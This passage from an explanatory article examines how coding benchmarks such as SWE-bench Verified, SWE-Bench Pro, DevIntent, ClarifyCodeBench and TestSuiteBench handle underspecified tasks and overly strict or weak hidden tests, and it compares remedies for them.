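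The audited tasks were unusually hard, so we can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of Verified is flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark, had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. *PAIChecker* (2026) found a related problem in 68 of the 500 tasks, where the developers' changes did not properly match the issue.

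Unstated requirements also make it harder to interpret a pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required the parameter `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django added it around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. That figure includes tasks whose tests are too weak as well as those whose tests are too strict.

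In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu looked for tests that are too strict. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and judged whether every correct fix that a competent developer could plausibly write would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models thought some such fix would fail. Among tasks that earlier evidence had already classified, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro.

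On average, the 30 best submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests for those tasks. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% passed. Loosening any test can let more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. In that case, 29% of the failed patches passed.

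The clearest case is pylint-4661, where the user wanted a program to follow a standard that puts its data in `~/.local/share`. The hidden test contradicts this by requiring a different folder, meant for temporary files, so a model that followed the issue carefully was sure to fail. None of the 30 submissions passed the original test, and all 30 passed a looser version.

If every patch that passed a loosened test counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 submissions would change rank. These gains are upper limits, because some patches may have errors that the loosened tests don't catch.

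Benchmarks also accept wrong solutions. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks and found that 34.4% broke a requirement of the task. But adding tests can cause more valid solutions to be rejected. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), when the developers of SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, they found new tests tied to the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove them.

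### Removing information on purpose

Reviewers have to judge what the text of a real issue leaves unspecified. Two benchmarks instead use complete tasks with information removed, so their creators know what is missing.

*DevIntent* has 49 problems based on HumanEval. The model receives a shortened request and one visible test, while hidden tests check the details that the researchers removed. Its main measure is the share of programs that break the hidden requirements among those that pass the visible test:

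$$\mathrm{IVR}=\frac{\text{programs that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one}}{\text{programs that pass the visible test}}.$$

The reported figure is the average over problems. It was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1.

One request is "Return the unique elements in a list." The visible test requires [-2,4,6] for the input [-2,4,4,6,6]. This rules out dropping every value that appears more than once, which would return [-2], but it doesn't determine the output order because the input is already sorted. The hidden test requires the sorted list [-2,0,3,5] for the input [-2,0,5,3,5,0,3], whereas keeping the first occurrence of each value would return [-2,0,5,3]. Every program that passed the visible test failed the hidden one. In another problem, the hidden rule was to return a number's prime factors in ascending order. Every program passed because the usual method finds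 the factors in that order.

The researchers acknowledge that their tests accept only one reasonable interpretation of each problem, so these rates measure how often a model's default differs from one author's preference. Most problems had a rate of either 0 or 100%, so more samples would rarely have produced the other behaviour.

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 competition problems and wrote a key question and answer for each deletion. In every round, the model either asks one question or submits its program. GPT-4o compares the model's question with the key questions. If it matches one, the model receives the answer. Otherwise, the reply is that there is no ambiguity on that point.

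One of the two measures rewards useful questions that come early. Suppose a task has $K$ key questions and the model asks $n$ questions. Let $h_i$ be 1 if its $i$th question matches a key question it hasn't yet asked, and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$\mathrm{TKQR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

If there are two key questions, a model that asks an irrelevant question and then a key one scores 0.39. But a model that asks one key question and stops scores 1, because the denominator covers only as many questions as the model asked. The other measure, which compares the number of rounds with the ideal number, penalizes stopping early.

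| Model | Questions asked (1.65 needed on average) | TKQR | Pass@1 after the dialogue | Pass@1 with the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8 | 43.8 |

These models, all from 2025 or earlier, usually started coding before they had the missing information. On tasks with two deletions, the best model asked both key questions only 8% of the time. The full-text scores are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests they come from only 80 problems, so the last two columns may not be directly comparable.

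Some of the deletions also left the task clear. One problem starts with a stack of 100 cards and allows at most 100 operations, each adding or removing one card. The researchers deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack would never be empty when a card had to be removed, but this follows from the two numbers. The failed program they show starts with no cards, which is a bug. In another example, they deleted a sample output but kept the requirement to find a *shortest* palindrome, and the program returned one that was too long. A model has no reason to ask a question in either case. If many other deletions are like this, the scores understate how well models recognize real gaps.

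### When a faulty program survives the tests

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) evaluates tests that a model writes, whereas the discussion so far was about whether fixed tests are fair to a program. The model is given a specification and writes tests, which are then checked to see whether they catch faulty programs. The benchmark covers 165 open-source applications, with an average of 74 *mutants* each. A mutant is a copy of the application with a change that breaks one requirement.

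If a mutant passes all the tests, the tests may be weak, or the specification may not have made the requirement clear. Egashira and colleagues had to tell these cases apart when building the benchmark because they wanted to repair unclear specifications before the final evaluation. A model classified each failure in trial runs using a "most natural interpretation" rule. Under this rule, the tests are at fault if someone who read the text in the most natural way would have avoided the failure, even if the text doesn't state the behaviour explicitly. The specification is at fault only if it is clearly missing something, ambiguous or misleading.

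Suppose a specification only requires removing duplicates, and the reference program keeps the first copy. A mutant that keeps the last copy survives because no test uses a list like [1,2,3,2,4]. Under the rule, the tests are at fault if keeping the first copy is the most natural reading. If neither reading is more natural, the specification is at fault, and a model adds the missing detail.

Requiring the most natural interpretation is stricter than requiring a reasonable one. Keeping the last copy, for example, may be reasonable without being the most natural choice. The rule also depends on who judges what is natural. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and refined the specifications and was later one of the models tested, so the final wording may suit that model particularly well.

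After these repairs, Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the mutants and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%. The other four models' tests each caught less than 40%. Most of the misses probably weren't due to misunderstanding, since 96% of Opus 5's tests were correct for the reference program, and its own implementations passed 92% of the reference tests. In one example, the specification allows a search command to take several files. The mutant ignores the second file, and Sol's test missed it because it used only one file.

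Egashira and colleagues also gave Sol the reference program to run. The share of correct tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could run the program to get the correct output for any input, but it still had to find the inputs that would expose the mutants.

Ordinary documentation is much less complete than the benchmark's specifications. On 30 applications, Sol's tests caught 25.5% of the mutants with the benchmark's specifications and 4.0% with the developers' own documentation. Underspecification also caused three times as many failures per test with the developers' documentation. A surviving mutant is therefore much better evidence of weak tests in this benchmark than in a typical project.

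### Four remedies and what they do to a score

A benchmark's maintainers can deal with an unstated choice in four ways, and each changes what a pass means.

| Remedy | What a pass then shows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the text | The model can build what a complete description specifies | The new text gives away the solution |
| Remove the task | The model can handle tasks that were clear already | The remaining tasks are less like ordinary work |
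| Accept several outputs | The program follows one of the accepted interpretations | Wrong programs pass too |
| Let the model ask | The model can find the gap and use the answer | The benchmark recognizes only the questions its creators expected |

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) fixes unstated requirements mainly by rewriting the instructions. In one task, a program lists the applications on a Mac and uses the folder name if it can't read an application's own name. Models returned "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample". The maintainers added that the program should remove the ".app" ending, and all five systems then solved the task, which none had solved before.

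After engineers revised a task in response to an audit, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix wrote a program from the new instructions. The revision stayed only if that program passed the hidden tests. This is a good check that the instructions are sufficient, but the task no longer measures whether a model notices when instructions are incomplete.

Removing a task is sometimes the only fair option. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests checked how the original fix was written, because describing that in the task would have revealed the solution. In total they discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, many because of faults in the grading software. The systems they tested now solve between 87.2% and 99.4% of the remaining 642, so the full benchmark hardly separates the best ones. Filtering also changes what kind of work the score represents. Epoch AI points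 out that Verified favours clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, unlike much of an engineer's daily work.

**Accepting several outputs** works best when the tests can check what the user sees. In django-11790, a test required a form's maximum length to be the number 255 and rejected a patch that stored the text "255". Both produce the same web page, so Aggarwal and Hu's looser test checks the page. Describing every output that should pass is harder. For example, their looser test for pylint-4661 would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

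**Letting the model ask** is closest to how people work with a specification's author, but the score also depends on how the simulated author answers. In ClarifyCodeBench, if the model asks a sensible question that isn't on the list, the simulated author replies that there is no ambiguity, which could be false.

### Is guessing the convention part of the skill?

There is a good argument against filling every gap in a benchmark's specifications. Engineers rarely receive complete instructions, and they are expected to work out details such as the usual type of error from nearby code and the project's conventions, without asking. A benchmark that states every such detail would not test this useful skill. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gave its investigating models access to each project's code, because the project's conventions often determine what the issue leaves unspecified. Aggarwal and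 Hu's judges had no such access, so some of the tests they flagged may be fair.

This argument justifies a hidden test only if the available evidence supports the output that the test requires. In the date example, the existing code's convention supports the submitted values, so a model that follows that convention fails the test. In the scikit-learn example, no convention could lead a model to the exact wording of the warning.

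Some cases require judgement. In a task that Yao and colleagues examined, users can send output to a file by writing a format, a colon and a file name. The instructions are unclear about whether the file name may also contain a colon. The reference program allows it, many passing programs don't, and no official test checks it. TestJack reports this as a flaw in the instructions and does not count it against the programs.

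Suppose nine out of ten competent developers would make the choice a test requires. Aggarwal and Hu's rule still counts the test as overspecified, because one reasonable fix fails. Under the rule in TestSuiteBench, the specification is probably clear enough. The first rule suits a score meant to measure whether programs are correct, and the second suits one also meant to measure judgement about conventions. Maintainers could estimate the proportion of developers who make the required choice by having several implement the original specification without seeing the tests. They could then report tasks that depend on an unstated but widely shared choice separately, so that a lower score on them wouldn't make a model appear worse at writing correct code.
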